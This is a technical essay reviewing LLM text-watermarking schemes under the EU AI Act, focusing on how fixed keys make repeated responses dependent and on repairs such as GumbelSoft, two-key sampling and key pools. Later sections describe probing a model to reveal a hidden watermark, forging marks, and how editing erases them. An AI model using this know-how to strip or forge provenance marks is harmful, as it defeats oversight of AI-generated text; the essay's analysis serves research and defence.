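Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the European market had until 2 December, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detailed requirements. Its signatories must mark generated text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) and forbid users to remove the mark, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a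 guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

European officials have so far judged marking methods mainly by how well they identify text. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists five criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. It defines reliability as marking that works consistently across different kinds of text and is hard to forge. None of the five definitions covers the independence of repeated responses. A provider that accepted weaker detection to protect independence would score worse on effectiveness and gain nothing on the other four.

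Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plans in a help page on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic said it was acting to comply with the AI Act and had signed the Code in July, as one of about 190 signatories that included other major providers. It describes Claude's watermark as "a version of" SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

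Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the text watermark, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The mark covers the Claude apps, the API and the coding agent Claude Code, and supported models accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a user changes the temperature or the settings that cut off unlikely tokens. Users otherwise cannot turn it off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organisations, including regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

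Claude's mark goes further than the law requires. It applies even to text that the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts, as Stan (2026) notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. Anthropic replies that a lightly corrected text contains too few of Claude's own choices to carry much of a mark. The Code's 200-token threshold matters more for repeated sampling, because a fixed key is most likely to make responses identical when they are short, and the Code does not require providers to mark short responses. The length of a response can't be known at its first token, but some requests cap it below 200 tokens. Leaving those responses unmarked would restore their independence and still comply with the Code.

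OpenAI chose a narrower rollout than Google. On 5 October 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI would mark output generated in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from the same day, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations and promises a phased approach in which researchers get access to detection first. Google already had SynthID-Text running in Gemini and has released the code for others to use, according to InfoQ (2026).

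Whoever runs a vLLM server decides whether to turn on vLLM's built-in Gumbel-max watermark, which Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026) introduced in *Watermarking in vLLM*. Once on, the watermark applies to every request that does not opt out, according to Guo and colleagues. An overseer who knows about the opt-out can therefore get independent responses from a watermarked vLLM server, but Claude's users cannot get them by request.

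Rialland and colleagues also report benchmark scores for Qwen3.5-27B with and without a two-key version of the watermark. Scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions rose or fell by one or two points, with overlapping error bars. This is the same kind of evidence as Google's, on a smaller scale.

### What single ratings cannot show

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. Without a watermark, each attempt at each question has a 60% chance of success. If a watermark's shared key fixes the outcome for each question, all attempts succeed on 60% of the questions and all attempts fail on the rest. A rater who sees one response per question finds 60% of the answers correct in both cases. Even twenty million such ratings would not distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in how responses to the same question relate to each other.

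A test for dependence needs at least two responses to each prompt, both with and without the watermark, and a count of how often they agree. The Gemini comparison did not report that count. In separate experiments on open models, Dathathri and colleagues found that both SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max made responses less diverse, though SynthID-Text balanced diversity and detection better. Guo and colleagues later confirmed that SynthID-Text makes answers depend on one another.

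Anthropic cites the Gemini test and the human ratings as evidence that watermarking has no practical impact on Claude, and says its own tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. These claims may well be true, but they are about individual texts. Anthropic has not published the number of tokens in a context, the number of rounds or how many responses the sampler's stored contexts cover. If Claude used the settings from the Nature paper, its repeated responses would be coupled. If the sampler stored contexts across all the responses to a request, those responses could be fully independent. Anthropic's public statements are consistent with either case, and nobody has published a measurement of coupling in Claude.

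Anthropic says that the watermark has nothing to act on when only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. This holds for a famous title because the model is nearly certain of it. But the sampler has no information about which word is right, so if the model is unsure of an obscure date and divides its probability among four years, the key helps choose the year. An overseer most needs to see the responses disagree on questions like this.

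Rialland and colleagues write that a watermark should not "systematically favour certain words, writing styles, or solutions to problems". The Gumbel-max rule meets that standard only on average over keys. Their post does list maintaining output diversity among the challenges of building the system.

### A challenge to the claim of unchanged quality

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It reports that watermarks make models state facts incorrectly even when the correct facts are in the prompt. If that held for distortion-free watermarks in general, it would undermine the case for them even among people who read only one response.

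Ye and colleagues gave models a passage from Wikipedia and a question about it, and compared answers with and without a watermark under the same settings. Each comparison used 1,000 pairs, split equally among numbers, identifiers such as names and codes, dates, and descriptive facts. They adjusted each watermark to reach the same detection rate. The table gives the net loss of accuracy for LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in percentage points. The net loss is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong minus the share that changed from wrong to right.

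| Watermark | Distortion-free per response by design | Loss at 50% detection | Loss at 90% | Loss at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green list | no | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET, a red-green list used only at uncertain tokens | no | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft, a randomised relative of Gumbel-max | no | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark, which reweights tokens but preserves their average probabilities | yes | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
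| SynthID-style | yes, with two competitors per match | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gumbel-max | yes | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Models from two other families gave similar results. The large losses for red-green lists are believable because those methods raise the probability of some words regardless of the facts. In one example under a SynthID-style watermark, the model changed the legal case "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson". The sentence still read well, which is why measures of fluency miss such errors. Raters comparing long explanations could easily miss them too, so the human study of Gemma answers does not rule them out.

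The losses for the distortion-free methods are harder to accept. An answer's correctness depends only on that one text, so average accuracy over keys cannot change if the sampler keeps the guarantee. Ye and colleagues recognise that these methods preserve average probabilities, but argue that the key can still lead to a wrong word in a particular response, and that earlier marked words can draw the model's attention away from the passage. Both can happen, but true random numbers also sometimes lead to a wrong word, and a distortion-free watermark should, on average, correct as many answers as it spoils.

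Something else must explain the net loss. The implementations may not have kept the guarantee. Ye and colleagues do not state how many candidates competed in each match of their SynthID-style watermark, and more than two would distort the text. They also do not explain how they adjusted the strength of Gumbel-max, which has no strength setting in its standard form. A distorting watermark would produce a loss that grows with the strength of the mark, as it does here.

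Another possibility is the choice of key. Ye and colleagues do not say how many keys they used. If they used only one, answers that follow the same phrase get the same keyed numbers, so 1,000 questions provide less independent evidence than they appear to. The reported margins of error may also be too small. With Unbiased Watermark, another distortion-free method, 7.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. For 1,000 pairs, the 3.6-point difference should have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, but the published interval runs only from 3.1 to 3.9.

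Two more tests would help to separate these explanations. A second set of unwatermarked answers, drawn with different random numbers, would show whether the comparison gives a net loss of zero when there is no watermark. Repeating the watermarked runs with many keys would show whether the losses average out. If they did, the guarantee would be sound, but a provider with one fixed key could still give every user the same wrong answer to a particular question, even if they asked again.

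## The view that adding some true randomness is a good enough repair

Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a film and then presses "regenerate" expects a different film, but a fixed-key Gumbel-max sampler can return the same one every time. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GumbelSoft*, worry that this would frustrate users, and Sander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues raise the same complaint. All of them put some true randomness back into the sampler. They want text that varies enough for users and a watermark that is still easy to detect, and they accept that repeated responses will not be exactly independent.

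### Softening the choice

GumbelSoft starts from the additive form of the Gumbel-max rule, which gives each token the sum ln p_v + g_v, where g_v = −ln(−ln r_v) is the keyed noise. Instead of taking the token with the largest sum, it draws one with true random numbers, giving token v a probability proportional to

exp((ln p_v + g_v)/τ).

Here τ is a temperature separate from the model's own. As τ approaches zero, the rule always picks the largest sum and so becomes Gumbel-max again. The table shows GumbelSoft applied to the weather example with the first key, under which Gumbel-max always writes "grey".

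| Token | p | ln p + g | Chance at τ = 0.3 | Chance at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| cold | 0.3 | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| grey | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Two responses that share these numbers agree 73% of the time at τ = 0.3 and 52% at τ = 0.5, compared with 38% for independent draws.

The mark survives because a token chosen over the most likely one usually has a high noise value too. The detector averages the noise values of the text's tokens. In unmarked text, the expected average is 0.577. Fu and colleagues prove that under the Gumbel-max rule, a chosen token with probability p has an expected noise value of 0.577 − ln p, which is 2.19 when p is 20%.

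They compared GumbelSoft with two other ways to add variety. One skips the watermark at randomly chosen tokens, and the other rotates the list of keyed numbers by a random amount for each response. To measure variety, they gave a Llama 2 chat model 20 prompts, 50 times each, and computed self-BLEU. They measured detection on 100 tokens by AUROC, the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

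| Sampler | Self-BLEU | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1.00 | 90.8% |
| Skips 40% of tokens | 0.69 | 81.0% |
| Rotates by up to 200 places | 0.69 | 64.2% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 0.75 | 91.1% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 91.2% |

Skipping weakens the signal because fewer tokens carry it. Rotation weakens detection, as using many keys does, because the detector must try every rotation. GumbelSoft avoids both problems. However, this comparison has no self-BLEU score for unwatermarked answers, so it ranks the repairs but doesn't show how close any of them comes to independence.

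GumbelSoft gives up the guarantee that each individual response follows the model's original distribution. Sampling from a softmax at temperature τ is equivalent to adding fresh Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, and picking the token with the largest sum. The sampler therefore adds noise twice, once from the key and once from true randomness. One unscaled draw of Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and adding more makes unlikely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, GumbelSoft at τ = 0.5 picks the unlikely one 12.7% of the time, averaged over keys.

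Fu and colleagues don't analyze this distortion mathematically, and they judged quality only by perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability. It rose from 1.98 for unwatermarked answers to 2.03 at τ = 0.3 and 2.22 at τ = 0.5. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the extra unlikely words made answers wrong.

### Two keys instead of one

TextSeal, the watermark from Meta, adds variety without this distortion by using two secret keys. At every token, the sampler makes a truly random choice between them, using the second key with probability λ and the first with probability 1 − λ, and then applies the ordinary Gumbel-max rule. Sander and colleagues set λ to 0.1 by default. Averaged over possible keys, the rule selects each token with the probability the model gives it, whichever of the two keys is used, so mixing them preserves those probabilities. If a context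 recurs within a response, the sampler can switch to the key it has not yet used for that context, and it needs true random sampling only at the third occurrence.

In the weather example, the first key produces "grey" and the second "mild". With λ at 0.1, nine in ten responses contain "grey" and one in ten contains "mild". "Cold", which the model gives a probability of 30%, never appears, because two keys allow at most two different words for the same context and probabilities.

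That is still enough for a user who wants a new text. Suppose a response contains twenty choices as open as the one in the weather example. With one key, two responses match on all twenty. With two keys, they do so about 9% of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost never at λ = 0.5.

The detector does not know which key the sampler used for a token, so it computes the usual score −ln(1 − r) under both keys and combines them:

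s = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂.

In unmarked text, this sum has mean 1, like the score for a single key, but its variance is λ² + (1 − λ)². In marked text, one of the two scores carries the signal. Sander and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratio falls to √(λ² + (1 − λ)²) times its one-key value, which is 90.5% at λ = 0.1 and 70.7% at λ = 0.5. To reach the same confidence as with one key, the detector needs about 1.2 times as many tokens at λ = 0.1 and twice as many at λ = 0.5. Testing each key separately would be weaker, because the other key's tokens would count as unmarked in each test.

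Sander and colleagues measured the trade-off by having Qwen3.5-27B answer 1,000 ELI5 questions twice each and plotting self-BLEU against detection strength for several ways of adding randomness. Two-key sampling was close to the best throughout. A method that skips the watermark at some tokens, regardless of how predictable they are, did slightly better where detection was strongest. In a separate comparison, TextSeal beat SynthID-Text at every level of variety. For SynthID-Text, the researchers used a statistical test instead of the trained detector that Google DeepMind favours, because the trained detector does not guarantee a false positive rate and they could not reproduce its results.

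TextSeal's detector can also run a small language model over the text to estimate how open each choice was, and give open choices more weight. With this weighting, the typical chance of unmarked text scoring equally high fell from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. The weighting improves detection without affecting variety, so a provider could use the gain to offset the weaker detection that comes with a larger λ.

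The same watermarked model did about as well as the original on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and common sense. Both averaged 70.6% at temperature 0.6, and at temperature 1 the watermarked model averaged 69.1% against the original's 69.3%. The clearest gap was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the watermarked model scored 3.7 points lower at both temperatures. The programs that failed only with the watermark all used type annotations such as List but left out the line that imports them. When Sander and colleagues reran some of the benchmarks with other seeds and keys, scores differed no more between marked and unmarked runs than between seeds or keys.

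A shared key could explain such a pattern. Programs often open with the same few tokens, so the same keyed numbers may determine, in problem after problem, whether an import line comes next. The key would then determine whether the line is repeatedly omitted or included. Sander and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their benchmark scores, like Google's user ratings, rate each response separately, so they can't be used to detect coupling. Self-BLEU compares responses, but it averages over whole texts and can easily miss one reused draw just before an answer.

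Two keys also suit speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the large model accepts or corrects. TextSeal uses one key for accepted tokens and the other for corrections, so the acceptance rate sets λ. In tests with three Qwen3.5 models, the large model accepted 29–46% of proposals, which suggests a fairly even mix of keys. But the mix can be much less even at a particular token. If the draft model's probabilities match the large model's there, the large model accepts nearly every proposal, so nearly all responses use the same key even when many tokens are plausible.

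### Tilting the probabilities

Wu and colleagues designed the β-watermark to reduce the damage when the sampler reuses its keyed numbers. The key and context determine a pseudorandom order for the vocabulary. The sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order on a line from 0 to 1 and splits the line at 0.5. It shrinks the first half to a total probability of β and stretches the second half to 1 − β, then draws a token with true random numbers. Tokens that lie wholly in the first half can't appear at β = 0, and there is no watermark at β = 0.5 because the probabilities don't change.

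Suppose the order is "mild", "cold", "grey" and β is 0.1. "Mild" fills the first half, so its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1, while "cold" rises from 0.3 to 0.54 and "grey" from 0.2 to 0.36. In the reverse order, "mild" has probability 0.9, "cold" 0.06 and "grey" 0.04. The two orders are equally likely, so the average probabilities are exactly the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The β-watermark is therefore distortion-free per response, provided the sampler does not reuse keyed numbers within the response.

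For a fixed set of keyed numbers, the probabilities still differ from the model's, but Wu and colleagues prove that the average total variation distance between them is at most 0.5 at β = 0 and shrinks as β grows. Under Gumbel-max, this average distance can come close to 1.

The table shows the effect of different values of β. The second column is calculated for the weather words and averaged over all six orders. The other columns give Wu and colleagues' measurements of the gap in translation quality between watermarked and unwatermarked responses to the same prompt, in BLEU points, and the detection rate for generated text.

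| β | Chance that two weather draws agree | Quality gap per prompt | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 1.24 | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 1.18 | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.03 | 89.1% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 0.95 | 71.1% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 0.86 | 40.7% |

Gumbel-max widens the quality gap beyond the 0.8 points expected by chance, and even β = 0 removes about nine tenths of that increase. The remaining gap is small because a little true randomness soon makes long responses diverge, after which they share fewer contexts. This doesn't help with a short answer after a fixed phrase. At β = 0, a shared context still removes nearly half of the natural disagreement between two weather draws.

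The β-watermark and two-key sampling trade detectability for independence at the same rate. In both methods, the extra agreement is proportional to the square of the signal per token, which in the β-watermark is proportional to 1 − 2β. Halving the extra agreement therefore roughly doubles the number of tokens the detector needs.

### How much independence two keys restore

With two keys, two responses that reach the same context share their keyed numbers if both use the first key or both use the second. The κ of the agreement formula is therefore

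κ = λ² + (1 − λ)².

This is 0.82 at λ = 0.1 and falls to 0.5, its lowest possible value, at λ = 0.5. Two-key sampling therefore keeps at least half of the coupling. If ten responses reach the decision with the same context and probabilities, they are worth about 1.2 independent responses at λ = 0.1 and about 1.8 at λ = 0.5. Adding more responses barely helps, because the limits are 1.2 and 2. In their toy model, Guo and colleagues measured agreement inflation of 82% and 51%, close to the predicted values.

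They also tested the two-key sampler that comes with vLLM, using Qwen2.5-7B and ten responses per request. The table shows the AUROC of the vote share, which is the chance that a question the majority got right has a higher vote share than one it got wrong.

| Task and format | No watermark | One key | Two keys, λ = 0.1 | Two keys, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 83% | 50% | 69% | 76% |
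| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 87% | 52% | 76% | 81% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 85% | 50% | 78% | 82% |
| GSM8K | 89% | 82% | 87% | 89% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 91% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

The second key restores much more than the theoretical worth of 1.2 responses might suggest, partly because responses can diverge before they reach the answer and partly because AUROC depends only on the order of the vote shares. At λ = 0.1, at least one of ten responses uses the second key at a given decision 65% of the time. If the model is confident, both keys give the same answer, but if it is uncertain, they often differ. One different response is then enough to mark the question as doubtful, even though the vote share is far from the model's probability. In the weather example, "grey" would typically get nine of ten votes, although the model gives it a probability of 20%.

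Other measures recovered less. All ten short TriviaQA answers were identical in 69% of requests at λ = 0.1 and 59% at λ = 0.5, compared with 36% without a watermark. With JSON, the majority answer was right 59.3% of the time without a watermark, 54.4% with one key, 53.7% at λ = 0.1 and 56.8% at λ = 0.5. These averages come from only three sets of keys, so differences of a point may be due to chance, but the default λ clearly did not repair majority voting on this task. With Ministral-3-8B, the AUROC for the same task was 79% at the default λ and 87% without a watermark.

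### What GumbelSoft restores

Guo and colleagues tested GumbelSoft on five models with their own sampler. The table gives the average results. The first four rows are for TriviaQA, and the first row includes only responses with reasoning before the answer. The last row covers all tasks. Losses are in percentage points relative to unwatermarked sampling.

| Measure | One key | GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 |
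|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with ten identical responses | 67% | 10% | 4% |
| Natural disagreement removed | 85% | 31% | 14% |
| Loss in majority accuracy | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Loss in AUROC of entropy over answer meanings | 27.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Loss in coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct response | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

GumbelSoft restores most of the variety among responses and most of the value of their disagreement as a warning sign, and its text is about as easy to detect as text marked with one key. It helps majority voting much less. By the variance formula, ten responses that lose 14% of their disagreement are still worth about four independent ones, so voting should regain more of its benefit than it does.

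The distortion of single responses probably explains part of the remaining loss. A harder mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, provides some evidence. With JSON answers and τ = 0.5, GumbelSoft removed at most 3% of the disagreement in any of the five models, yet majority accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.7 points in all five. Methods that keep responses exactly independent lost less than one point on average. A long solution contains many draws, GumbelSoft makes an unlikely token slightly more likely at each one, and one bad step is enough to spoil a calculation.

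### The reply from long answers

Supporters of these repairs can argue that people mostly use repeated sampling for problems that need reasoning, where coupling matters much less. The GSM8K results support this argument. With two keys, no request in either format returned ten identical responses. At λ = 0.5, the majority answer was right 92.2% of the time in the plain format and 91.9% with JSON, against 92.8% without a watermark. GumbelSoft at τ = 0.5 stayed within 1.2 points of unwatermarked accuracy for every model and both formats. In these problems, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the shared closing phrase begins.

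The default setting of two-key sampling did slightly worse, at 91.2% and 90.9%, though three sets of keys are too few to establish this loss firmly. The MATH-500 results suggest that length both helps and hurts GumbelSoft, because longer responses have more room to diverge but also more chances to go wrong. Reasoning did not protect the TriviaQA results, since a model may reason for several sentences and still be unsure of a name or date when it writes the answer.

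Sander and colleagues acknowledge that TextSeal "trades diversity, not quality, for detectability", and that this may hurt people who choose the best of several responses. They expect the loss to be small because reinforcement learning has left modern reasoning models with little entropy, though they write that nobody has yet measured this across model families. Lower entropy does make coupling harmless at most tokens, since the model would have chosen the same word anyway. But the numbers from two keys repeat just as often as before at tokens where several words are still likely, which is where someone sampling repeatedly hopes the responses will differ.

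## The view that responses must be exactly independent: giving each response its own key

On a stricter view than the one behind GumbelSoft and two-key sampling, a watermark should be jointly distortion-free, whatever the prompt. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) made an early case for this view in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They pointed out that Aaronson's method seemed to hide its effect only if no two outputs shared a run of text of a certain length, and that a user can choose prompts that force such runs. Users with no ill intent do this when they ask for answers in JSON. The paper also argues that people use these models for so many purposes that any noticeable change will probably do harm somewhere.

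A provider can keep responses from sharing keyed numbers by recording used contexts, or by giving each response numbers of its own.

### A pool of keys

Suppose a provider holds L secret keys and uses a single key throughout each response. Different keys give unrelated numbers even for the same context, so two responses with different keys can both contain "So the answer is" and the answers that follow will still be independent.

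If the sampler picks each response's key at random from a pool of L keys, two responses get the same key with probability 1/L, which is the value of κ in the agreement formula. Guo and colleagues tested a pool of 16. With that pool, ten responses all get different keys only 2.6% of the time, but even if all ten reach the answer with the same context, they are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones. On TriviaQA, random keys removed 4.8% of the natural disagreement between answers, compared with 85% for a single key.

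The sampler can also give each response a different key, a method Guo and colleagues call stratified keys. This requires at least as many keys as responses. It reduces κ to 0, so the responses are jointly distortion-free.

That guarantee covers only one request. If the pool has only ten keys and the user repeats the request, the server uses the same ten keys again, and Gumbel-max gives the same ten short answers in some order. However often the user repeats the request, the answers provide no more information than ten independent ones would. If a program instead collects its ten responses through ten separate calls, a server that doesn't keep track of earlier calls can only pick keys at random, and κ goes back up to 1/L.

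### Hiding the mark and resisting forgery

Researchers proposed key pools for other reasons. In *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) wanted to hide a model's watermark from its users. They first built a test, Water-Probe, that uses coupling to reveal a watermark. The tester tells the model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" and then answer an open question, such as naming a country with a large population. The string fills the keyed context, so it biases the answers the same way every time, and a different string biases them differently. If switching strings has a similar effect on two similar questions, the model probably has a watermark. On a scale where 0 means unrelated effects and 1 means identical ones, the Gumbel-max watermark averaged 0.85 over nine models, while unmarked models averaged 0.03.

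Their defence, Water-Bag, draws a key at random for each response from a set that also contains an inversion of each key. A key and its inversion shift the probabilities in opposite directions, so the two results average to the model's own probabilities. With a red-green list, adding the inversion of a single key cut the similarity from 0.42 to 0.05. A second version of the probe has the model begin with a few random words and compares only responses that begin with the same words. With this version, the similarity was still 0.34 for one key and its inversion, and 0.16 for a set of eight.

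An inversion can also remove coupling at a single token. In the β-watermark example, one order of the weather words gives "mild" a probability of 0.1 and the reverse order gives it 0.9. If the sampler makes a truly random choice between the two orders for each response, with equal probability, "mild" appears with probability 0.5 whatever the keyed numbers are, and its appearance in one response is independent of its appearance in another. Some dependence remains over several tokens, because the same order is used for the whole response. Gumbel-max has no inversion in general. It gives "grey" a probability of 1 under the first key, so no second set of probabilities can bring the average down to 0.2.

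Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, use a pool of keys to defend against forgery. A forger collects marked responses, learns which words the key makes more likely, and writes harmful text with the same pattern so that the provider appears responsible. To prevent this, the provider picks a key at random for each query and accepts a text as its own only if exactly one key gives a significant score. If a forger has learned from responses marked with different keys, the forged text tends to get significant scores on several of them. With four keys, the success rate of one attack fell from 64–87% to 15–26%, depending on the watermark and the test prompts.

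If a forged text sets off each of r keys independently with probability p, the chance that it sets off exactly one is

rp(1 − p)^(r−1).

This is largest when p is 1/r, which gives an upper limit of 50% for two keys and 42% for four. Adding more keys never lowers the limit below 37%. The limit holds however many responses the forger has collected, but it does not cover a forger who can sort them by key. When Aremu and colleagues gave the attacker key labels to learn from, forgeries succeeded up to 65% of the time. They tested red-green lists, which leave the draw random. Gumbel-max might make sorting easier, because two long responses to the same prompt that match word for word almost certainly used the same key.

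The rule that exactly one key must match can cause trouble for people who sample repeatedly. A program that merges passages from several responses may produce a text that matches several keys, as a forgery would. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing such cases rather than automatically making an accusation.

### The price of testing every key

A detector that has to try every key needs a stricter threshold. With one key, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text, if the scores follow a normal distribution. With L keys, an unmarked text that passes each test with probability a passes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − a)^L. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

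a = 1 − 0.99^(1/L),

which statisticians call the Šidák correction. For ten keys, a is about 0.1%, and the threshold rises to 3.09 standard deviations.

The average score of a marked text, measured in the same units, grows with the square root of its length, so the length needed to catch half of all marked texts grows with the square of the threshold.

| Keys tested | False positive rate per key | Threshold | Tokens needed, relative to one key |
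|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.57 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 4.26 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 5.61 | 5.8 |

The amount of text needed grows slowly with the number of keys, and even a million keys require only about six times as much text as one. But computing time grows in proportion to the number of keys, and a short response doesn't contain the extra tokens. Aremu and colleagues missed at most 3% of genuine texts with up to four keys, but their texts were 800 tokens long and carried a strong red-green mark. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, where responses were often much shorter, ten keys lowered the detection rate for every combination of model and task. Editing makes the loss worse. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite marked texts of 200 tokens and measured detection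 by the F1 score, which falls with both missed texts and false alarms. The score was 0.84 with one key and 0.70 with eight.

A pool of two keys, with one picked at random for each response, has a κ of 0.5. TextSeal reaches the same κ when it mixes two keys evenly within each response, but its detector then needs twice as many tokens as with one key, while the pool's detector needs only 1.2 times as many. However, the pool gives only two different texts for the same prompt, at least until a context repeats, while TextSeal's mixing gives long responses far more variety.

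### A long list with a random starting point

In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) take the random numbers from a secret list instead of computing them from the text. The provider and the detector share this list, which has n entries, each holding the random numbers for one token. For each response, the sampler starts at a random place in the list and moves through it in order, returning to the top if it reaches the end. One of their samplers applies the Gumbel-max rule to these numbers. Shared template runs no longer matter, because the numbers depend only on the place in the list.

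Two responses may still use some of the same entries. Suppose the list has 20 entries, each response has three tokens, and the first response uses entries 5, 6 and 7. The second overlaps with it if it starts anywhere from entry 3 to entry 7. That is five of the 20 possible starting points, or 25%. For two responses of m tokens each, the chance is

(2m − 1)/n,

provided the list is at least 2m − 1 entries long.

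Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that T responses of m tokens each are nearly indistinguishable from independent ones if the list has many more than mT² entries. To illustrate how much computation detection takes, they use ten responses of 100 tokens and a list of 10,000 entries, which only equals mT². Any two responses then have a 2% chance of using overlapping parts of the list, and the chance that at least one of the 45 pairs overlaps is 61%. Reducing that chance below 1% would take about 900,000 entries.

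Most overlaps do little harm to voting, however. Two responses with different starting points use the shared entries at different places in their texts, so their answers are coupled only if both reach the answer at the same entry, which happens with probability 1/n. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that 256 entries were enough to avoid a noticeable loss of quality. With a list that short, two of ten responses share a starting point and come out identical in 16% of requests, but the ten votes are still worth 9.7 independent ones.

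A server that tracks its position in the list can avoid overlaps completely by giving each response an unused stretch. A list of 10,000 entries is then enough for 100 independent responses of 100 tokens each, and ten such responses need only 1,000 entries.

The detector isn't given the starting point, so it has to try every possible one, which takes about as much computation as testing n keys. In experiments with news text and models not trained to follow instructions, the Gumbel-max version needed only four to eight more tokens for detection when the list grew from 64 to 4,096 entries. Instruction-following models write more predictable text. With one such model, Alpaca-7B, a list of 256 entries and a median length of about 100 tokens, the detector recognised only about a quarter of responses at the 1% level.

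Searching a list of 10,000 entries for a match to a 100-token text took 2.2 seconds on a laptop, and 900,000 entries would take over three minutes. A different sampler in the same paper cut the time for 10,000 entries to 0.004 seconds, but it needs two to three times as many tokens for the same confidence.

In return, the mark survives editing well. A replaced word affects only its own position, and the detector can allow for inserted and deleted words when it lines up the text with the list. For two of the models, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect the mark in passages of 35 tokens even after randomly editing 40–50% of the tokens.

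### Letting the response supply its own seed

Christ and colleagues get fresh numbers for each response from a single key. Their sampler begins with true random numbers. After each token, it adds −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. This total, which they call empirical entropy, measures how many random bits went into the text so far. Once the total is high enough, the sampler uses the text so far as a seed and computes all later numbers from the secret key, the seed and each token's position.

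In vLLM, a truly random opening often fails to make responses independent, because it drops out of the keyed context after four tokens. In the scheme by Christ and colleagues, the opening affects every later draw, so two responses use the same numbers only if their openings are identical. If the opening contains 64 bits of entropy, the probability that a second response repeats it is below 1 in 10^19. The scheme is therefore undetectable in the cryptographic sense that Song and Shahabi favor, even to a user who chooses each prompt based on earlier responses.

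This guarantee leaves short texts unmarked. The three weather words carry 1.49 bits on average, so an opening of 64 bits would take 43 such choices before the first marked token. Ordinary text would take longer because it contains many nearly certain tokens. A one-word answer is never marked and is therefore fully independent. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable scheme must leave low-entropy text unmarked. Their main scheme reliably detects a response of L tokens once its total entropy reaches the order of λ√L, where λ is the security parameter. A response four times as long needs only twice the total entropy, so longer texts can be more predictable per token and still be detected.

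Edited text is a bigger problem. If someone changes one word of the seed, the detector computes the wrong numbers for everything that depends on it. A second version of the scheme can detect the mark in any unbroken passage with enough entropy, but a few scattered changes may leave no such passage. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that such a scheme would need seeds of about ten tokens for ten responses of 100 tokens from Alpaca-7B. They also estimate that replacing roughly one token in ten would make the mark undetectable. Their estimate allows seeds with only about 10 bits of entropy, so a stricter threshold would make the mark even more fragile. Guo and colleagues tried a related design that mixes a response's opening into its later contexts. A single insertion or deletion removed the mark from 76 positions on average, compared with 4.4 for ordinary four-token contexts.

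### Logging a seed for each response

A provider can also leave the text unmarked and keep a record of how the sampler produced it. The ordinary sampler in vLLM already uses the Gumbel-max rule, with noise from a random number generator that can have a different seed for each request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses such seeds to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises.

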